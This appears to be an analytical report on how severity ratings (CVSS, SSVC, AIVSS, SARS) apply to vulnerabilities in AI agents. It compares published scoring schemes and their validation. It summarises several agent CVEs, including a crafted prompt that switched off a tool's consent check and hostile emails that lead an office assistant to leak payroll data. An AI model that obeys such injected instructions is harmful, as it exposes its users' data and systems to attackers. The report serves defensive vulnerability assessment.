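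OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers attacks in which third-party text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent". Eligibility therefore depends on how likely the attack is to succeed, so an injection that rarely works might not qualify, even though an attacker can keep trying.

### Flaws in five agent products

OpenClaw's best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the software that connects the agent to other programs. Microsoft describes it as one-click remote code execution through a hijacked WebSocket, a type of connection that stays open between a web page and a program. One click by the victim could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Requiring a click lowers a flaw's severity score. CVSS version 3.1 rates an easy network attack that needs no account and gives full control of one system at 8.8 (high) if the user has to do something and 9.8 (critical) if not.

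CVE-2026-40068 was a flaw in the approval check of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a folder before it runs commands stored there. An attacker could build a code repository that pointed to a folder the victim had already trusted, so Claude Code ran the attacker's commands without asking. CVELogic, which republishes CVE records, lists a score of 7.7 (high). The score is probably below critical because the victim has to download the repository and start Claude Code inside it.

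NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* describes a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser that let any page on an openai.com address call privileged browser functions. An attacker who exploited a separate flaw in OpenAI's forum could use these functions to see browsing history and to open or close tabs. OpenAI scored the Atlas flaw 6.0 (medium) under CVSS version 4.0. It rated the attack complexity as high, which lowered the score. NVD had not added its own score. The fix lets fewer sites call the functions.

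A flaw in how Operator displayed web pages, CVE-2025-7021, let an attacker cover the screen with a fake browser window and capture whatever the user typed into it, such as a password. The copy of the CVE record at cve.yack.one lists scores of 6.9 under CVSS 4.0 and 6.5 under CVSS 3.1, both medium. Under CVSS 3.1, 6.5 is the score for an easy network attack that needs the user's participation and exposes confidential data without changing anything.

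Unlike these four attacks, a fifth depends on persuading a model. The GCVE record for CVE-2026-78379 describes a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for building agents. One tool runs Python code and asks a person for consent first. An attacker could use a crafted prompt to call that tool through another tool, which runs several calls in a batch, and pass it a setting that turned off the consent request. The attacker's code would then run on the agent's host computer. Amazon could fix this with an ordinary update because the consent check was software, not a judgment by the model.

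Ordinary software bugs fit the CVE catalogue's rules much better than a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources does. Microsoft counts 99 CVEs published in 2025 for MCP-related software, but such counts leave out many of the ways people attack agents.

### From a rating to a decision

Organisations need more than a severity score to decide which flaws to fix first. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), a speaker from the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but an organisation needs information about active attacks and its exposure to decide the flaw's priority. Another speaker, from Qualys, wanted records to show how flaws combine into attack paths.

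Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions about the flaw and its setting, and the answers determine the response, which ranges from waiting for the next routine update to acting at once. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes answers to three of the questions for many flaws: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control of the affected component.

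CISA's assessment of CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection flaw in the software development platform GitLab, was no exploitation, not automatable and total impact, according to the record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. CISA gave EchoLeak the same assessment except that it judged the flaw automatable, a difference the CVSS base score does not reflect. All else being equal, a team using SSVC would therefore deal with EchoLeak first.

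SSVC answers are still uncommon in the records that CNAs supply. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* recommends that AI companies use their models to produce these answers when reporting flaws in other people's software. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA has given US federal agencies a new matrix for setting priorities, in which the most urgent flaws are those that are exposed to the internet and easy to exploit automatically. A flaw in an assistant that reads email from anyone could well meet both conditions.

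SSVC is mostly for flaws in products already in use. OWASP's guide to AIVSS includes release gates, which are earlier checkpoints where a company approves or blocks a new version. OWASP also wants AIVSS scores to inform later decisions about whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

A gate that blocked every flaw with a high or critical AIVSS score would stop all ten of OWASP's worked examples, but all ten would pass if an assessor rated the mitigations as strong. A company using such a gate would need good evidence for that rating, such as repeated test attacks on the finished agent.

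### How a new permission changes the severity

The office assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, and this same flaw can be rated anywhere from trivial to critical. The table applies Microsoft's classification and CVSS version 3.1 to four versions of the assistant. The ratings are based on the assumptions that the attack is easy, that the assistant reads email without being asked, and that all the damage falls within one system.

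| What the assistant can do | What a hostile email can achieve | Microsoft's rating | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise email | A misleading summary | Content-related issue | 5.3 (medium) |
| Also search files and show links | Payroll data leaves when the user clicks a link | Important | 7.1 (high) |
| Also send messages without approval | Payroll data leaves without a click | Critical | 8.2 (high) |
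| Also change financial records without approval | The attacker can alter the accounts too | Critical | 9.1 (critical) |

In its severity classification for Windows, Microsoft rates a flaw that combines with by-design behaviour to produce a more serious class of vulnerability at the more serious class. The same rule would make sense for agents, whose most dangerous features are usually there by design.

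The supplier often won't know that a rating has gone out of date. Connecting a payment tool to the assistant doesn't change the product's code, and the CVE Program advises CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) not to treat well-documented configuration changes by authorised users as vulnerabilities. The customer who connects the tool therefore has to notice the change and rate the flaw again.

In AIVSS, that means redoing the CVSS score as well as the capability factors, because the new tool changes the impact of the attack.

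The risk from a new memory store is harder to rate. If the assistant only summarises email, memory could lead it to produce misleading summaries for months instead of just once, but Microsoft would still rate the flaw as a "content-related issue", and the AIVSS score would rise only slightly.

Reassessment therefore has to include old findings that looked harmless. A company may have closed a report about an assistant's misleading summaries without fixing the flaw, because the assistant had no way to send data out. If the company later gives the assistant a messaging tool, attackers could use the same flaw to steal payroll data, so someone has to remember to reopen the report.

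## Do severity ratings agree with each other and with the evidence?

Published ratings conflict on whether a company should deal first with memory poisoning or tool misuse. Ghosh and colleagues rate the impact of memory poisoning as medium and that of tool misuse as low. OWASP's worked examples reverse the order, with tool misuse scoring 9.9 and memory manipulation 8.9.

Three other works rate some of the same risks. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 groups of AI flaws from 0 to 1. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) gives average CVSS scores for malicious agent skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) labels 12 example failures as high or critical. The table shows the nearest match in each scheme, with a dash where there is none.

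| Risk | Ghosh and colleagues | OWASP's example | Muhammad and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Syed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Low | 7.1 (high) | 0.756 (high) | 3.57 (low) | – |
| Tool misuse | Low | 9.9 (critical) | – | – | Critical |
| Memory poisoning | Medium | 8.9 (high) | – | 4.54 (medium) | – |
| Abuse of privileges | High | 9.7 (critical) | 0.705 (high) | 4.08 (medium) | – |
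| Supply chain | Low | 9.7 (critical) | 0.682 (moderate) | 2.30 (low) | – |
| Data exposure | Medium | – | 0.756 (high) | 1.84 (low) | High |

No row has the same label throughout. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the schemes measure different things under similar names. Ghosh and colleagues sort risks by impact, Muhammad and colleagues mix impact with likelihood, and OWASP scores one incident for each risk.

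### One component or a whole scenario?

Ghosh and colleagues' ratings may differ from OWASP's because their grid rates a component's failure by itself, while OWASP rates everything that follows from it. This explanation fits tool misuse best. OWASP's scenario, in which the attacker infects a company's internal systems, already scores 9.4 under CVSS, so nearly all of the gap comes from the choice of scenario.

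The other two gaps have a different cause and arise mostly when the AIVSS formula adds points for what the agent can do. Before that step, OWASP's memory example has a CVSS score of 5.8 (medium) and its goal manipulation example has a score of 2.1 (low). Ghosh and colleagues also rate memory poisoning medium and prompt injection low. The added points raise both OWASP examples to high. The matching ratings may be a coincidence, since CVSS also counts how easy an attack is.

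Even for tool misuse, the explanation is incomplete. Ghosh and colleagues define the risk to include tool calls that an attacker manipulates to steal data or run malicious code. A low impact rating is hard to defend under that definition, whether it covers only the component or the whole system. They rate chaining several tools as high, so they may have had single, minor misuses in mind for the low rating.

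The grid is also inconsistent internally. It lists agent deception at two levels, and the accompanying text calls deception among several agents "very high impact". Anyone comparing the grid with another scheme has to choose one of these ratings first.

### Agent skills scored two ways

Hossain and colleagues compare CVSS with a score of their own on the same skills, which removes the problem of mismatched scenarios. A language model reads a skill's instructions and code, without running anything, and rates five dimensions from 0 to 3:

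- redirection: how easily text can change what the skill does
- data: how sensitive the information it handles is
- irreversibility: how hard its actions are to undo
- spread: how many people or systems the harm can reach
- chaining: how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) combines them on a scale from 0 to 10:

SARS = (2 × redirection + 1.5 × data + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × spread + 2 × chaining) ÷ 2.7

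The same model also chooses the CVSS values, and ordinary software calculates the CVSS score from them. The paper gives the average CVSS score and average dimension scores for each type of flaw. Putting those dimension averages into the formula gives the last column below.

| Flaw type | Average CVSS | Average SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.65 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.34 |
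| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.20 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.67 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.19 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.09 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.11 |
| No issue | 0.00 | 1.67 |

CVSS and SARS put the flaw types in almost the same order, although Hossain and colleagues conclude that CVSS misses dangers contained in plain-language instructions. They emphasise data exposure and supply chain flaws, which average below the medium band on CVSS even though the model classifies such skills as "suspicious". These are the only two types that change places between the scores, and their SARS averages differ by 0.02. SARS mostly raises the scores of all the malicious types and brings them closer together, so a team that used it to decide which type to address first would reach much the same decision as with CVSS.

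The low CVSS average for data exposure may also come more from the model than from CVSS, which has a metric for loss of confidentiality. EchoLeak stole data through plain-language instructions and still scored 7.5 and 9.3. The model's prompt requires it to rate every attack as remote and easy. OWASP's example of missing logs, also remote and easy, scores 5.3 with a single low impact, so an average of 1.84 suggests that the model rated many of these skills as having no impact.

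The labels weaken the comparison further. One model assigned the CVSS values, the five dimensions and the verdict together, so a "suspicious" verdict is not independent evidence that the CVSS score is too low. The labels for the 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills come from the same team's companion paper, and some flaw types include few skills (memory poisoning has nine). Detection rates also ranged from 35% to 95% across the four models used as judges.

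Hossain and colleagues' accuracy figures are also inconsistent. They report that their system flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones, which would be a precision of 1.00, but their results table lists 0.96, which would fit about three false alarms. In their main case study, the model gave a desktop-control skill a CVSS score of 10.0 and recorded that attackers were already exploiting it, though the skill's files could hardly have shown that.

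### What a simulated score can show

Muhammad and colleagues try to base their ratings on real incidents. They rate each group's likelihood from 0 to 5 by how often it appears in more than 1,200 records, mainly from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They rate impact from 1 to 5 by rules, such as 5 for leaked personal data and 4 for a security compromise. Prompt injection gets a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4.

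They multiply the two numbers and put the product through a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact ÷ 25)

For prompt injection, U is 0.909. The final score is 0.35 × U plus an amount that depends on the deployment, including how exposed the system is and how closely it is regulated. For the general-purpose assistant in the paper, that amount is 0.4375 for every flaw, so prompt injection scores 0.756. Five other groups, including deepfakes and leaks of personal data, get exactly the same score.

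The deployment amount works much like the minimum score in AIVSS. Any flaw in this assistant must score between about 0.44 and 0.77, so none can reach the critical band, which starts at 0.85. The curve makes the worst combinations stand out less, although Muhammad and colleagues intend it to make them stand out more. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

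They then simulate the score 1,000 times, varying likelihood and impact by up to 10% and the deployment settings by a few hundredths. For prompt injection, the median score is 0.7548, and 90% of scores are at or below 0.7706.

This shows that small changes to the inputs make little difference to the score, but not that the inputs are right. If the likelihood had been 2, the score would have been 0.653, which is only moderate and below the typical simulated range of 0.73 to 0.77. The paper calls the median "the most likely risk outcome", but the simulation doesn't model attacks or losses.

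The likelihood rating of 5 is debatable. Prompt injection was too rare to make the top ten in the 6,639 incidents behind OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications. Part of the difference could come from definitions, because Muhammad and colleagues group jailbreaks and leaked prompts with prompt injection. People also report only some incidents, so neither count measures how often attacks happen.

### Do different people give the same CVSS score?

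If analysts can't agree on the severity of an ordinary software flaw, they are unlikely to agree on that of a flaw in an agent. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each assess a few common flaws under version 3.1. The participants had used CVSS for six and a half years on average.

The participants agreed least about scope, the metric for whether an attack reaches beyond the flawed component's security boundary. For each of five flaws, about 60% said an attack would stay within that boundary and 40% said it would reach beyond it. Their agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database also disagreed about scope for EchoLeak, and this study suggests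 that such disagreement is normal.

Participants also disagreed about user interaction. In one flaw, an attacker's code is stored on a web page and runs when somebody visits it. FIRST's guidance implies that the visit counts as user interaction, but only 58% of participants said so. If the office assistant reads a hostile email only when its user asks it to, raters would similarly have to decide whether that request counts as user interaction.

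When 59 of the participants assessed the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed a severity rating.

Neither years of experience nor FIRST's training courses made a measurable difference. The training result is weak evidence because only 11 participants had taken the version 3.1 course and 13 the version 3.0 course. Participants who used the official documents, or knew the answers to questions about them, did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents.

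Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that experts had found difficult, so their results probably exaggerate how much people disagree about CVSS as a whole. They summarise an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which used mostly flaws chosen at random and an older version of CVSS. In it, 38% of the ratings were in a different severity band from the official one.

All of these flaws were in conventional software. Flaws in agents are likely to be harder to rate, because agents' tools and shared memory make it less clear where the flawed system ends.

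### Can CVSS tell attacks on language models apart?

Raters who agree perfectly still learn little if every attack gets the same score. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) used CVSS and three other methods to rate 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model theft. They found that the ratings varied very little from attack to attack. Methods with more general questions distinguished between the attacks somewhat better than CVSS did.

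Three language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers averaged them and reviewed the reasoning. To test this procedure, they compared its ratings with official ones for nine known software flaws. The CVSS values matched completely for seven of the nine, but those for SSVC, the decision-tree method, matched for only one. The CVSS matches are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because the flaws dated from 2014 to 2019 and the models could have seen the official scores in training.

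Averaging could have hidden some differences between attacks. More importantly, low variation doesn't prove that CVSS is wrong, because the attacks might be about equally severe when nobody specifies what the model is connected to. To show that CVSS misses real differences, the researchers would need an independent measure of each attack's damage.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the problem comes from scoring each attack in isolation. They argue that CVSS can provide "meaningful differentiation where isolation-level metrics cannot" when it is used to score whole paths through a system.

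Their results only partly support this. Path scores differed between sets of defences, but almost all the undefended branches in their healthcare example scored 7.5, the highest score their set-up allows, because they give each harm a single high impact. CVSS version 3.1 gives the same weight to a high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so dangerous medical advice and leaked records are rated equally severe.

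The reply is stronger as an argument for rating a specific system. The CVSS score for the same hostile email rose from 5.3 to 9.1 as the office assistant gained tools, because each tool changed what the attacker could achieve. Combining the steps of a path can't produce such differences if every path ends in the same impacts.

### Where the ratings come from

Most of these ratings are their creators' opinions. Syed and colleagues call theirs "author-assigned illustrative assessments" and say nobody has validated them empirically. They considered how widely a harm could spread, whether it could be reversed, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether someone could detect the problem in time.

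They also assumed a typical high-stakes setting, which helps explain why all 12 examples are rated high or critical. Some of the choices between those two labels are hard to follow. An agent that sends spam to get more email replies is rated critical, but one that deletes active files because their names contain "old" is rated only high. Deleting the files could easily be worse if judged by reversibility.

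When OWASP surveyed the contributors to its framework in December 2025, they ranked access control violations as the most severe risk, closely followed by attacks on critical systems and goal manipulation. Tool misuse, memory manipulation and attacks on coordination between agents ranked in the upper middle. Missing logs and cascading failures ranked lowest, although some contributors' explanations suggest that they saw these as consequences of other failures rather than as harmless.

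The survey, the list of ten risks and the worked examples in OWASP's document each rank a different risk as most severe. The survey puts access control first. The list, which OWASP says is in descending order of severity as experts assessed it, starts with tool misuse, puts cascading failures third and ends with goal manipulation. The worked examples also put goal manipulation last, but they give their highest score, 10.0, to attacks on the coordination of several agents.

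The survey's respondents were contributors to the framework, so the survey is not external, although OWASP calls it an "external validation signal". It also measured opinions about broad categories, so it can't confirm the score of any particular flaw.

The averages for the ten risks were close together, spanning at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as interdependent, but disagreement among the contributors would also produce close averages. If half of them ranked a risk first and half ranked it last, its average would be in the middle.

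### What validation would require

In a proper test, several analysts who had not helped design the scheme would independently rate the same flaws in specific agents. The researchers would lock the ratings, publish how well the analysts agreed, and later compare the ratings with the losses that followed. Because the scores only rank flaws, the main question would be whether higher-rated flaws tended to cause larger losses when attackers exploited them.

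The phrase "when attackers exploited them" matters because a flaw can be correctly rated as severe and still cause no loss if nobody exploits it. Companies also fix the highest-rated flaws first. If they do this well, those flaws may cause less damage than medium-rated ones, making a good rating scheme look bad. Researchers would therefore need to record when each company fixed a flaw and how many agents remained exposed.

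A few enormous losses would complicate any comparison. The Binance theft alone would outweigh thousands of ordinary incidents in an average, so the result could depend on whether the sample included it.

Researchers could get some evidence sooner by giving several agents the same flaw in isolated environments, attacking them, and counting the files exposed or destroyed. Ghosh and colleagues have released records of more than 10,000 runs of NVIDIA's research assistant, with and without attacks and defences. Those records show how attacks spread through one agent, but they contain no payments or deleted files to compare with a severity rating.

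### What incident data exist

Each of the available records lacks something the full test needs. The AI Incident Database describes real failures, but Muhammad and colleagues note that it has no structured scoring. OWASP's incident records helped to rank categories, but ranking categories doesn't measure the losses from each incident. For many catalogued software flaws, CISA publishes whether anyone has exploited them, but that doesn't show the resulting losses.

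The best-documented cases have gaps too. EchoLeak has two official severity scores but no known victims. The Binance theft has a known loss, but it involved an internal AI tool, and public catalogues rate products with outside users.

The coding agent failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected may be the most useful starting point for testing severity ratings, because many involved lost data and some involved lost money. The researchers graded severity after seeing the damage, so their grades can't show whether ratings predict harm. But new raters could judge each failure from a description of the agent's permissions and its error, without the outcome, and researchers could then compare those ratings with what happened. Users mostly report failures that upset them, so this test could show whether the ratings rank reported failures correctly, but not how often agents fail.
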